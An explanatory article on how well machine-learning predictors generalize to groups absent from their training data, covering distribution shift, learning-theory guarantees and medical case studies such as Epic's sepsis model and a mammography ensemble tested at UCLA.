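# How well machine-learning predictors work on groups absent from their training data, and when this can be guaranteed

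## Background: groups, samples and the meaning of a guarantee

A predictor is a rule that takes known facts about a case (the input) and returns a guess about something not yet known (the outcome). Machine-learning methods build such rules from past cases with known outcomes. A bank might use a predictor to judge whether an applicant will repay a loan, and an ecologist might use one to identify the animal in a photograph. Users need to know how often the predictor will be wrong, and they usually estimate this by testing it on cases not used in training. That estimate can be accurate for the population the test cases came from but badly wrong for the people or places where the predictor is later used.

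Suppose 20 hospitals pool their records to train a model that uses a patient's age, vital signs and blood results on admission to predict whether the patient will die within 30 days. The developers keep some patients' records out of training, and the model is right for 95% of those patients. A 21st hospital, which supplied no records, now wants to use the model. Should it expect 95% accuracy on its own patients? *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) starts from much the same situation, in which well-funded research centres have the data to build diagnostic tools, and rural hospitals could use those tools but lack the data to build them.

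### Error, and the population it belongs to

A distribution describes how often each combination of input and outcome turns up. A group is a set of cases with its own distribution, so the example has 21 groups, one per hospital. (Theory papers usually write "domain".) The error of a predictor f on a distribution D is the probability that f gets a case from D wrong:

err_D(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], for a case (x, y) from D

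Accuracy is one minus this error. The subscript matters because a predictor's error is defined only for a particular distribution. A model trained on one hospital's data can have a higher error at a second hospital than the second hospital's own model does.

We cannot observe err_D(f) directly, but we can estimate it by counting f's mistakes on a random sample from D. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calculates how large the sample must be. Under a normal approximation, the error measured on 10,000 test cases lies within one percentage point of the true error with about 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid at every sample size, the chance that an estimate from n cases is off by t or more in a given direction is at most exp(−2nt²). This bound raises the requirement to about 15,000 cases. Halving the margin of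 error requires four times as many cases.

All this assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the population. If the 20 hospitals set aside a random tenth of their patients for testing, the result estimates the predictor's accuracy on the pooled patients of those 20 hospitals, in the proportions and years in which the hospitals supplied records. More test patients from the same hospitals will narrow the margin of error, but they provide no information about the 21st hospital without an assumption about how it resembles the others.

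Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* also describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The start-up took its sick samples from patients and its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, and a test on a random subset of those samples would have confirmed this. But the students also differed from the patients in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease.

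### How 95% overall can contain 60%

The pooled figure can mislead even within the 20 hospitals. Take 1,000 test patients, of whom 900 came from home and 100 from nursing homes:

| | Patients | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From home | 900 | 890 | 98.9% |
| From nursing homes | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the cases. A group with a tenth of the patients can therefore lower overall accuracy by at most ten percentage points. Overall accuracy can also change when the model is used at a new hospital, because the groups' shares may differ. If half of the 21st hospital's patients came from nursing homes and the model's accuracy within each group stayed the same, its overall accuracy there would be about 79%.

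Gaps of this size do occur. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds mostly over land. A standard network trained on these pictures to tell the two apart reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Its accuracy on the training images was at least 99.9% in every combination, so training accuracy did not reveal the gap.

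### Little data, hidden groups and new groups

Complaints that a predictor "fails on some groups" run together three situations that need different remedies.

In one case, the group is known but has little data. Suppose one of the 20 hospitals is small and rural, and supplied 60 patients to the test. The developers know which records came from it, so they can measure accuracy there, but only roughly. The calculation that gave a margin of one point for 10,000 cases gives about 13 points for 60. The bird pictures are another example. Of 4,795 training images, 56 showed a waterbird on land, and the researchers knew which 56. More data from the group would help, and a training method that gives the group more weight might too.

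A hidden group is present in the training data, perhaps in large numbers, but no label identifies it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model's overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sick case above a random healthy one, was 0.87 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A radiologist who looked through the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat a collapsed lung. After the drains were labelled, the AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected patients already under treatment, although the untreated patients are the ones in danger.

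The overall score alone could not have revealed this. Someone had to look at the errors, or at clusters of similar images, and think to check for drains. Developers cannot count on their existing labels to identify such groups either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), also on medical imaging, observes that the groups in which models fail do not always match the most readily available metadata.

The 21st hospital is a new group. The training data contain no cases from it, labelled or unlabelled, so neither reweighting nor carefully auditing the existing records can measure the model's accuracy there. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for studying such problems, describe the difference in terms of mixtures. The training distribution is a weighted sum of the group distributions P_d, with weights q_d, and the distribution in use is a sum of the same kind with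 different weights. They call the problem subpopulation shift when every group in use had a positive weight in training, and domain generalization when every group in use had weight zero in training.

It is not always clear whether a group counts as absent from the training data. A group may be present but so rare that it is effectively absent, and one of the *WILDS* datasets has satellite images of regions covered in training, taken in later years that the training data doesn't cover. A new group can also contain hidden subgroups. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes intensive-care models that performed comparably at outside hospitals, but whose risk estimates were liable to be too high or too low for particular subgroups of patients there.

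### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the cases on which people use the predictor. To say what kind of difference, one can split the joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of an outcome given the input, which is what most predictors try to learn.

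Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. For example, the 21st hospital might serve a retirement town. Its patients are older, but they run the same risk as patients elsewhere with the same age, vital signs and blood results. A model that has learned this relation well may then work there without losing accuracy. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) illustrates this with a curved relation. A flexible curve still fits when the inputs move to another part of the range, while a straight line, which only approximates the relation locally, can benefit from retraining with more weight on that part. Both models have little basis for prediction where the source data contain no cases. If the 20 hospitals admitted nobody over 90, their records cannot show how risk varies beyond that age.

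Under label shift (also called prevalence shift or prior probability shift), the frequency of the outcomes, p(y), changes, while the distribution of features given each outcome, p(x | y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still used during a January outbreak. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but the probability that a patient with a given symptom has it changes. Suppose that 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. A coughing patient then has pneumonia with probability 0.9% at a prevalence of 0.1%, and 32% at a prevalence of 5%. So p(y | x) also changes under label shift, but Bayes' rule fully determines the change once the new prevalence is known, and the model's predictions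 can be corrected without retraining.

With concept shift, the relation between input and outcome, p(y | x), changes, and no such formula is available. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy haze on chest X-rays, which doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and the same haze COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models of student learning, calls concept shift perhaps the most difficult of the three to adapt to, because p(y | x) is what the model is meant to estimate.

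Differences between real hospitals usually involve more than one kind of shift. The 21st hospital may have older patients, more of some diseases, and a laboratory that measures potassium differently. The three definitions are still useful because a method that corrects for one kind of shift can do harm under another, and because each is an explicit assumption that people can dispute.

### What a guarantee is

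The hypothesis class is the set of predictors from which training chooses, for instance all weighted sums of 30 inputs with a cut-off. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the predictor in the class with the lowest average error on the pooled training data. A very flexible class is risky because, for almost any sample, it contains a predictor that fits the data, including the noise.

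The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures that flexibility. It is the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Straight lines can separate three suitably placed points on a plane in all eight ways, but cannot separate any four points in all sixteen, so lines on a plane have VC dimension 3. Weighted sums of 30 inputs with a cut-off have VC dimension 31.

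With these terms one can state the standard guarantee, which Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, sets out in detail. Choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. If the training cases are independent draws from a distribution D, and there are enough of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ ERM returns a predictor whose error on D is within ε of the lowest error in the class. "Enough" means a constant times

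(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε²

For the class with VC dimension 31, and ε and δ both equal to 0.05, the expression comes to about 13,600 cases before multiplying by the constant. The statement does not depend on the distribution D.

A guarantee is generally a statement that holds with a given probability under named assumptions. It can fall short in several ways. The sample may be in the unlucky fraction δ for which the statement fails. The best predictor in the class may itself be poor, so that coming within ε of it is of little use. The required sample may also be impractically large. Dive into Deep Learning notes that guarantees of this type for deep neural networks may require trillions of examples where thousands suffice in practice. Sterkenburg adds that the probability describes the training procedure before the sample is drawn and, strictly, does not apply to the particular predictor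 that results.

A test result measures how one finished predictor performs on one population. It requires no theory of how training works, which is why people who build deep networks mostly rely on it. Hoeffding's inequality turns the result into a guarantee, but only for the population that supplied the test cases. In medicine, the word "validated" tends to obscure this limit. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* notes that readers wrongly take the word as a sign of approval for clinical use. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue against calling any model validated. They distinguish internal validation, on patients from the population that supplied the training data, from external validation, on patients from another place or time. They regard a single external success as a snapshot of performance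 in one setting, and write that even good results at tens of varied locations would not fully assure good performance at the next.

Both the 95% guarantee and the ERM guarantee concern the wrong distribution for the 21st hospital. A guarantee for a new group needs a further assumption that ties that group to the source groups, because we could learn nothing from 20 identical hospitals about one unlike them. One might assume that only the mix of patients differs, or that all 21 hospitals are random draws from one population of hospitals. These are strong assumptions, and the staff of the 21st hospital may well know facts that count against them, such as a different laboratory or a ward that takes only transfers.

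## What happened when predictors met new populations

Before the 21st hospital has its own results, its staff can look at how other predictors performed in new places. Most of the detailed evidence comes from medicine, where outside teams can check predictions against recorded outcomes. Some predictors did little better than guessing, while others performed almost as well as before. In several of the best-known failures, it is still unclear how much of the loss was due to the new population rather than other causes.

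### Predicting recovery from schizophrenia

In January 2024, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues reported an unusually direct test in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, using the records of 1,513 patients from five randomised trials of antipsychotic drugs. Two trials enrolled adults with chronic schizophrenia, and the others enrolled adults in a first episode, older adults and teenagers. They trained an elastic net (a regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful inputs) to predict whether a patient would meet standard criteria for remission after four weeks. Its 217 inputs were all known at the start of treatment and included symptom scores, psychiatric history, blood tests and the assigned treatment.

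The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the model correctly rules out). Guessing scores 0.5 however common the outcome is, which matters here because 47% of the first-episode patients went into remission and only 24% of the older adults did.

| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Models above chance |
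|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients as in training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Two thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 appeared when the models were tested on new patients from the same trial. This was ordinary overfitting, since the models had fitted noise in their training patients. Testing on a different trial lowered the score by another 0.06, but a model that scores 0.60 in its own trial has little room to fall. Pooling four trials could have helped the models learn which relations hold everywhere, but it did not change the average score. Random forests, a more flexible method, showed the same pattern.

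Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. First, patients may differ too much between trials, because one diagnosis covers people at very different stages of illness, but even the most similar trials gave poor results. Second, the records may lack important facts, such as patients' social circumstances, which earlier work had linked to outcomes in first episodes. Third, recovery may depend on the context of the trial, including how it recruited, whom it admitted and how it gave treatment. These features are the same for every patient in a trial, so a model trained on that trial alone cannot learn their effect. If they change how symptoms relate to recovery, the problem is concept shift.

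Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, proposed another explanation, that the models had too many inputs for the number of patients. To test this without differences between trials, they pooled the patients of 18 placebo-controlled trials and drew training and test sets at random, in the sizes that Chekroud and colleagues had used. With 33 inputs, an elastic net reached a balanced accuracy of 0.58. When they added 184 simulated inputs that carried no information, it dropped to 0.54, the same figure Chekroud and colleagues had found on unseen trials, even though the training and test patients here came from the same pool.

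Hieronymus and colleagues then tested a combination of five models, using only the 33 inputs, on three trials that had played no part in training. Its balanced accuracy was 0.63 after training on 384 patients and 0.68 after training on 4,384, so some ability to predict remission carries over to new trials. The experiment shows that useless inputs are enough to cause a failure like the one in 2024, but not that they caused that one. The results may also look better than they should, because the researchers chose the 33 inputs partly for their promise in earlier and preliminary analyses. Even at a balanced accuracy of 0.68, the combination misclassifies about a third of patients, averaging the error rates for those who recover and those who do not.

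Models also transferred fairly well between two groups that differed more. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, used a trial of 594 people with established schizophrenia (average age 41) and a European trial of 323 people in a first episode of psychosis (average age 26). After three months, 31% of the older group and 68% of the younger group were in remission. A model trained on the older group to predict remission had a balanced accuracy of 69.0% in that group and 63.5% in the younger one. A model trained on the younger group had a balanced accuracy of 62.4% in that group and 65.7% in the older one.

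These models used 91 inputs, with between three and seven patients per input. Chekroud and colleagues had about five or six patients per input in their pooled models, so the number of inputs can't be the full explanation. The inputs here may have been better. They included cognitive tests, and a timed symbol-matching task was among the important predictors of remission in both groups.

Accuracy also depended on the outcome being predicted. When Coutts and colleagues predicted how severe patients' symptoms would be after three months, the predictions of the model trained on the older group had a correlation with actual severity of 0.68 in that group and 0.4 in the younger group. When they predicted the percentage change in symptoms, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.2. People who start out very ill tend to be more ill later too, so a model can predict later severity moderately well even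 if it is poor at predicting who will respond to a drug. Clinicians choosing treatments care about that response, which the model predicted poorly even in the group it was trained on.

### A mammography model that worked in Sweden

The schizophrenia models were weak to begin with. The Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, a public competition, produced a much stronger ensemble of 11 models that estimates the likelihood of cancer from a screening mammogram. Its training data came from 144,231 examinations at Kaiser Permanente Washington, a health system in the north-western United States. The ensemble's AUC was 0.90 there and 0.92 in a Swedish cohort of 166,578 examinations, so its performance did not drop in the new population.

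In *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation*, Hsu, Hippe and colleagues (2022) then ran the unmodified ensemble on 37,317 examinations of 26,817 women at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). About 59% of the examinations with recorded ethnicity were of White women, whereas the Washington and Swedish cohorts were predominantly White. The AUC fell to 0.85, and none of the 11 component models scored above 0.83 on its own.

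A loss of 0.05 may sound minor, so it helps to look at false alarms. UCLA's radiologists found 82.6% of the cancers, with a specificity of 93.0%. At a cut-off that found the same share of cancers, the ensemble's specificity was 69.7%. In 1,000 examinations of women without cancer, that is about 303 false alarms against the radiologists' 70. (This comparison shows how far the ensemble was from usable at UCLA. It does not show how much the ensemble lost in the move, for which one would need the same comparison in Washington.)

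The competition had also produced a version that takes the radiologist's verdict as an extra input. Its AUC was 0.94 in Washington, 0.94 in Sweden and 0.935 at UCLA, so anyone who looked only at that version would have seen almost no loss. But the radiologists' input was keeping the AUC high. At UCLA, the combination's sensitivity and specificity were no better than those of the radiologists alone, although it had improved on them in the original competition.

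Among women who had already had breast cancer, the combination found 59.6% of new cancers, while the radiologists alone found 85.0%. Hsu and colleagues point out that the public datasets used to develop most of the models usually left these women out, and that scars from earlier surgery can look like tumours. Among Hispanic women, the combination raised somewhat more false alarms than the radiologists alone, with a specificity of 89.4% against 92.6%. Its AUC was otherwise similar across ethnic groups.

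The paper calls for more diverse training data, including more diverse medical histories. Its figures suggest that medical history was the bigger problem. Scanner differences are an unlikely cause, since all three health systems used similar equipment. Someone at a new hospital could not have foreseen these problems from the Swedish result, which was good.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to a large share of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for it.

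In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 of their hospital's own admissions and found an AUC of 0.63. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. At that alert level the model also missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

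Singh attributed the model's failure at Michigan to differences in how the two evaluations were done, and added that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had already acted. The timing matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and predicting sepsis is easy and not very useful once a doctor has prescribed antibiotics. The drop to 0.63 therefore combines the effects of a change of hospital and a change in how the model was evaluated. To separate them, someone would have to score the same Michigan patients under Epic's definition too.

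Later work has confirmed the low figures but hasn't settled the cause. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the original model, covering 11 hospital sites and more than 900,000 patients. The pooled AUC was 0.65, and the AUC at every site was below the bottom of Epic's range. Nine of the sites came from one study of networked hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12% of admissions, had the two lowest AUCs. Sampling error accounts for almost none of this spread. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites other external tests with an even wider range of AUCs, from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

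The same meta-analysis covers other tools from Epic, and some of them travelled well.

| Epic tool | AUC given by Epic | AUC in outside tests | Range across sites | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | – | 1 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 15 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 7 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 3 |
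| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 2 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 11 |

A clear-cut outcome does not guarantee that a tool will work as well in a new population. The deterioration tool predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, and hospitals are less likely to disagree about those than about who has sepsis. But missed appointments are just as easy to record, and the tool that predicts them lost 0.15. Perhaps the reasons for missing appointments vary more from place to place than the signs of physical deterioration do. A high initial score does not protect a tool either, since the end-of-life model started at 0.89 and lost 0.13.

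Some of the lowest site scores come from narrow groups of patients. The readmission tool had an AUC of 0.51 among 467 patients receiving antibiotics by injection or infusion outside hospital, compared with 0.69 to 0.76 in the other six populations. The deterioration tool's lowest score, 0.63, came from 500 patients with COVID-19. If the 21st hospital wanted a predictor for one specialised ward, a good average over general admissions would be weak evidence that it would work there.

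Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, and it is clearly better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, while version 1, running silently, had 0.65 to 0.84. The improvement is real, because both versions were tested on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis. But all four systems had first adjusted version 2 to their own past records, so the study does not show how it would perform at a hospital that had supplied no data.

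Even after that adjustment, the sites differed considerably. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. A hospital that borrowed another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. The evaluation excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model's early scores for them are unreliable. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

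The reported AUC also depends on what counts as one prediction. The figures of 0.82 to 0.92 treat each hospital stay as a single case. But the model issues a new score every 15 minutes, and when Wong and colleagues evaluated each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC was 0.75 to 0.86. A hospital comparing its own AUC with a published one has to count predictions the same way, or the two may differ even if the model performs equally well.

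### Successful transfers

Duke University in North Carolina trained a sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, on patients from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio in 2020 and 2021. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960. The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives the model's original AUC at Duke as 0.882 in one place and 0.83 in another, both below the Ohio range.

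The model transferred very well across several years and two states, from a university hospital to a community health system. It probably helped that the researchers kept the definition of sepsis from their earlier work when they tested the model in Ohio, so it predicted the same outcome at the new hospital, unlike in the Michigan test of Epic's model. The high AUC may also partly reflect the mix of patients in an emergency department, many of whom plainly do not have sepsis and are easy to rank below a septic patient.

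The AUC was also a poor guide to which department would benefit most. It was highest, at 0.960, in an emergency department with no hospital attached. But when the researchers set each department's alert threshold so that 20% of alerts were correct, the model caught 27% of sepsis cases in that department and 76% at the busiest one, where the AUC was 0.919.

The largest recent example concerns cancer. Li, Tian and Su (2026), in *Saga*, describe a model that predicts the course of a patient's disease from records, scans and tissue images. They trained it on 322,959 patients at 88 centres. For predicting whether the cancer would progress within a year, its AUC was:

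- 0.882 for other patients at the same 88 centres
- 0.871 for later patients at those centres
- 0.856 for 34,602 patients at 24 centres that had supplied no training data.

The loss at new centres was 0.026, which most users would accept. Li and colleagues also left out one centre at a time and found an average AUC of 0.849, with a standard deviation of 0.021 between centres. If AUCs are normally distributed across centres, about two thirds would fall between 0.83 and 0.87, and an unlucky centre might be near 0.81. For the 21st hospital, this spread is more useful than the average, because the hospital's own AUC will be a single draw from that distribution.

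To get this result, the developers translated diagnoses, treatments and laboratory results into common vocabularies and units, and excluded records with conflicting key dates. A new hospital that skipped this work could not expect the same accuracy. The 24 new centres also resembled the old ones in some basic respects. For example, 63.9% of patients in each set had data on drug treatment.

*Dual-Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Prognostication* (Moayedikia, Fin and Wiil, 2025) presents a model that predicts how soon people with mild memory problems will develop dementia, using data from 43 American research centres. Its concordance index, a measure much like an AUC but for the order in which patients reach an outcome, was 0.83 overall and above 0.90 at every held-out centre. It would be odd for a model to do better at every new centre, although it can do better in a new place than where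 it was trained, as the Swedish mammograms show. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the result is weak evidence of transfer.

### Which results reach the journals

All these cases come from the small and unusual minority of predictors that somebody tested elsewhere and then wrote about. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* (Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues, 2024) notes that psychiatry has ample research on prediction models but that researchers rarely examine how the models perform in other clinical settings. There are reasons to suspect that the published record overstates how well predictors work in new populations, and also reasons to suspect that it understates this.

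The published record could be too favorable because developers run many of the tests. The team that tested Sepsis Watch in Ohio included staff of the Duke institute that developed the model, and Saga's developers tested it themselves. A developer whose model fails at the next hospital may prefer to fix it without reporting the failure. This doesn't make the published successes false, but nobody knows how many failures went unpublished.

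Independent teams can have the opposite incentive. The failure of a product used at hundreds of hospitals makes news, as it did for Epic's sepsis model, while a finding that a tool works about as described attracts less notice. Journals may also favor reports of failure. The near-perfect transfer of Epic's deterioration index has received less attention than the sepsis model's failure, though the evidence for it comes from more sites.

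Selection also tends to inflate a model's original score. Researchers and buyers choose models that scored well where they were developed, and part of a high score is usually luck, so some decline at the next site is likely even if the two populations are identical. This can't explain much of the decline in the mammography case, because the ensemble had already maintained its score in Sweden.

The hospitals that publish are not typical either. Patel and colleagues had 40 site results across all of Epic's tools, many of them from university medical centres. Epic told Wong and colleagues that version 2 of the sepsis model alone was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025. That version did worst at the two health systems whose data came only from large referral hospitals, where patients are sicker and their cases more complicated. If this pattern is general, the published figures may be too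 pessimistic for community hospitals. But a small hospital may also have messier records and fewer staff to set up the model, and journals would seldom report those problems.

Publication is also slow. Studies of the original sepsis model were still coming out in 2024, two years after Epic had released its replacement. They were still relevant to the more than 100 organisations using the original in August 2025. A hospital that finds a published figure for its predictor should check which version the figure describes and whether the study sites had first adjusted the model to their own patients.

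## Choosing the claim and the assumption behind it

A developer who tells the 21st hospital that the model "works at new hospitals" could mean that the error will be below, say, 10% at this hospital, that it will be below 10% at nine out of ten new hospitals, or that the average error over all new hospitals will be low. The last claim is weaker than it sounds. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that an average error of 25% could come from a predictor that is always right in three quarters of the groups and always wrong in the rest.

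The hospital should decide which claim it needs before looking for evidence, because different claims depend on different assumptions about how the new group relates to the source groups. None of these claims follows from the source data alone.

### Twenty identical hospitals

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues use the case of identical source hospitals and a very different new one, and one can make the argument exact. Imagine two versions of the 21st hospital, A and B, which admit the same patients. Every patient who dies in version A survives in version B, and the reverse. The training data are the same in both cases, so training produces the same predictor f. Whenever f is right about a patient in version A, it is wrong about that patient in version B, and therefore

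err_A(f) + err_B(f) = 1

In at least one version, f is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. This holds for any number of source hospitals, any number of patients and any training method.

One of the two versions isn't credible, because low blood pressure would have to protect patients in it. But the belief that bodies work alike in different hospitals comes from medicine. The records of 20 hospitals can't establish it for a 21st, so a guarantee has to assume it.

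Without such an assumption, a guarantee can only be relative to other predictors. Dwork and colleagues discard every predictor in the hypothesis class whose error exceeds a set limit at any source hospital, then guarantee that the chosen predictor will do about as well at the 21st hospital as the worst of those remaining. This is useful if the source hospitals are varied enough that all the remaining predictors do well at the 21st. If the source hospitals are identical, some of the remaining predictors may do terribly there, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a terrible result.

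### Why unlabelled records do not solve the problem

The 21st hospital can usually supply something, such as the ages, vital signs and blood results of its own patients, even if it hasn't linked them to outcomes. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked whether such unlabelled records, together with labelled records from a source group, are enough. They considered three assumptions:

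- Covariate shift: a given input carries the same risk in both groups.
- Similar inputs: the two groups have nearly the same share of patients in every set of inputs on which two predictors in the class could disagree.
- A shared good predictor: one predictor in the class has a low error in both groups.

It is enough for learning to succeed that the new group's inputs resemble the training inputs and that a single predictor works well on both groups. If only one of these conditions holds, no algorithm can guarantee success, even under covariate shift and with unlimited data.

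An example with a single input shows why similar inputs and covariate shift are not enough. The input is a blood value between 0 and 1, reported to three decimals. The last digit is always odd in the source group and always even in the new group, and the 500 possible values in each group are equally common. The predictors in the class are cut-offs, which predict death for every value below some number. The inputs are similar, because the probability of any range of values differs between the groups by at most 0.2 percentage points. Covariate shift also holds, because no value occurs in both groups, so no value can have a different risk in each.

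Now suppose that every source patient survived. The patients in the new group may all have survived too, or all died. Both possibilities fit the assumptions and give the same available data. As with versions A and B, any predictor's error rates under the two possibilities add up to 100%. The theorem states that for every algorithm and every sample size, there is a relation between input and outcome for which the error in the new group is at least 50%, with probability at least 50%.

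Real data have the same problem as the contrived example of odd and even digits. Two patients almost never match exactly on 30 inputs, so assuming covariate shift alone hardly restricts what can happen to new patients. The assumption becomes useful when combined with a second one, that patients with similar inputs have similar risks, which most doctors would accept for most inputs.

In the other construction, one predictor works well on both groups, but their inputs differ. Source patients are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. Those below 0.85 die, those between 0.85 and 0.95 survive, and those above 0.95 die. The best cut-off for this group, with survival predicted above it, is 0.85, which is wrong only about the top 5%. The new hospital admits only patients above 0.95. If they die, like similar source patients, the cut-off of 0.85 is wrong about all of them. A common remedy is to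 reweight the source records to resemble the new patients, which moves the cut-off to 1 and removes all the errors. But if the new patients survive, the original cut-off was right about all of them, and reweighting makes every prediction wrong.

In both cases some cut-off does well in both groups, and unlabelled records can't show which case is the real one. (If the new patients survive, the relation between input and outcome has changed at the top of the scale. Ben-David and colleagues restore covariate shift by using odd and even values there.)

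These results concern the worst case. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) argues that worst-case analysis gives too much importance to problems that are hard but rare. It instead puts a probability distribution over the possible combinations of source group, new group and true relation, and studies the average error. For example, someone who was 99% sure that patients with even values fare like those with odd ones would predict survival for everyone in the new group and expect an error of 1%.

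This is a more sensible answer than 50%. But the 99% is a prior belief about the new group, and in this example no number of source patients would change it. The average-case approach still needs an assumption linking the groups, which it puts in the prior. Unlike a yes-or-no assumption, a prior lets people express partial confidence.

### Hidden groups: the overall error divided by the group's share

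A claim about a hidden group needs much less, because the group's cases are already part of the population on which developers measured the error. If the group makes up a fraction a of that population, then

err = a × err_group + (1 − a) × err_rest

The last term cannot be negative, so

err_group ≤ err / a

If a model's overall error is 2% and a group makes up 5% of patients, then among 1,000 patients the model is wrong about 20, and 50 belong to the group. All 20 errors could fall on those 50 patients without changing the overall error, so the error in the group could be as high as 40%, which is the limit the formula gives.

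The limit rises quickly as groups get smaller. With the same overall error of 2%, it is 10% for a group with a fifth of the patients and 100% for a group with a fiftieth, so any error rate is possible under the formula for groups of that size or smaller. A new group has a share of zero, so even a very low overall error places no limit on the error at the 21st hospital.

Uncertainty in the overall error grows by the same factor. If developers measured the 2% on 10,000 random cases, the true figure could easily be 2.3%, which would raise the limit for the 5% group to about 45%.

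*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) reverses the question by fixing the highest acceptable error and finding the smallest population share for which every group at least that large stays within it. With an overall error of 2% and a maximum of 10%, the simple formula divides the first by the second and gives a share of 20%.

That answer is pessimistic, because it allows for a "group" made up of only the patients about whom the model is wrong. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, note that a high observed loss can be random noise rather than a sign of a high expected loss. The limit is lower if we consider only groups defined by chosen attributes, such as age and race. It is then the average risk of error among the 5% of patients whose attributes carry the highest risk.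 Li, Namkoong and Xia chose 5% for a dataset on doses of the blood thinner warfarin because the smallest racial group made up that share of patients aged 50 or over. The lower limit doesn't cover a group that the chosen attributes don't identify, such as patients without a chest drain in a dataset that records only age and race.

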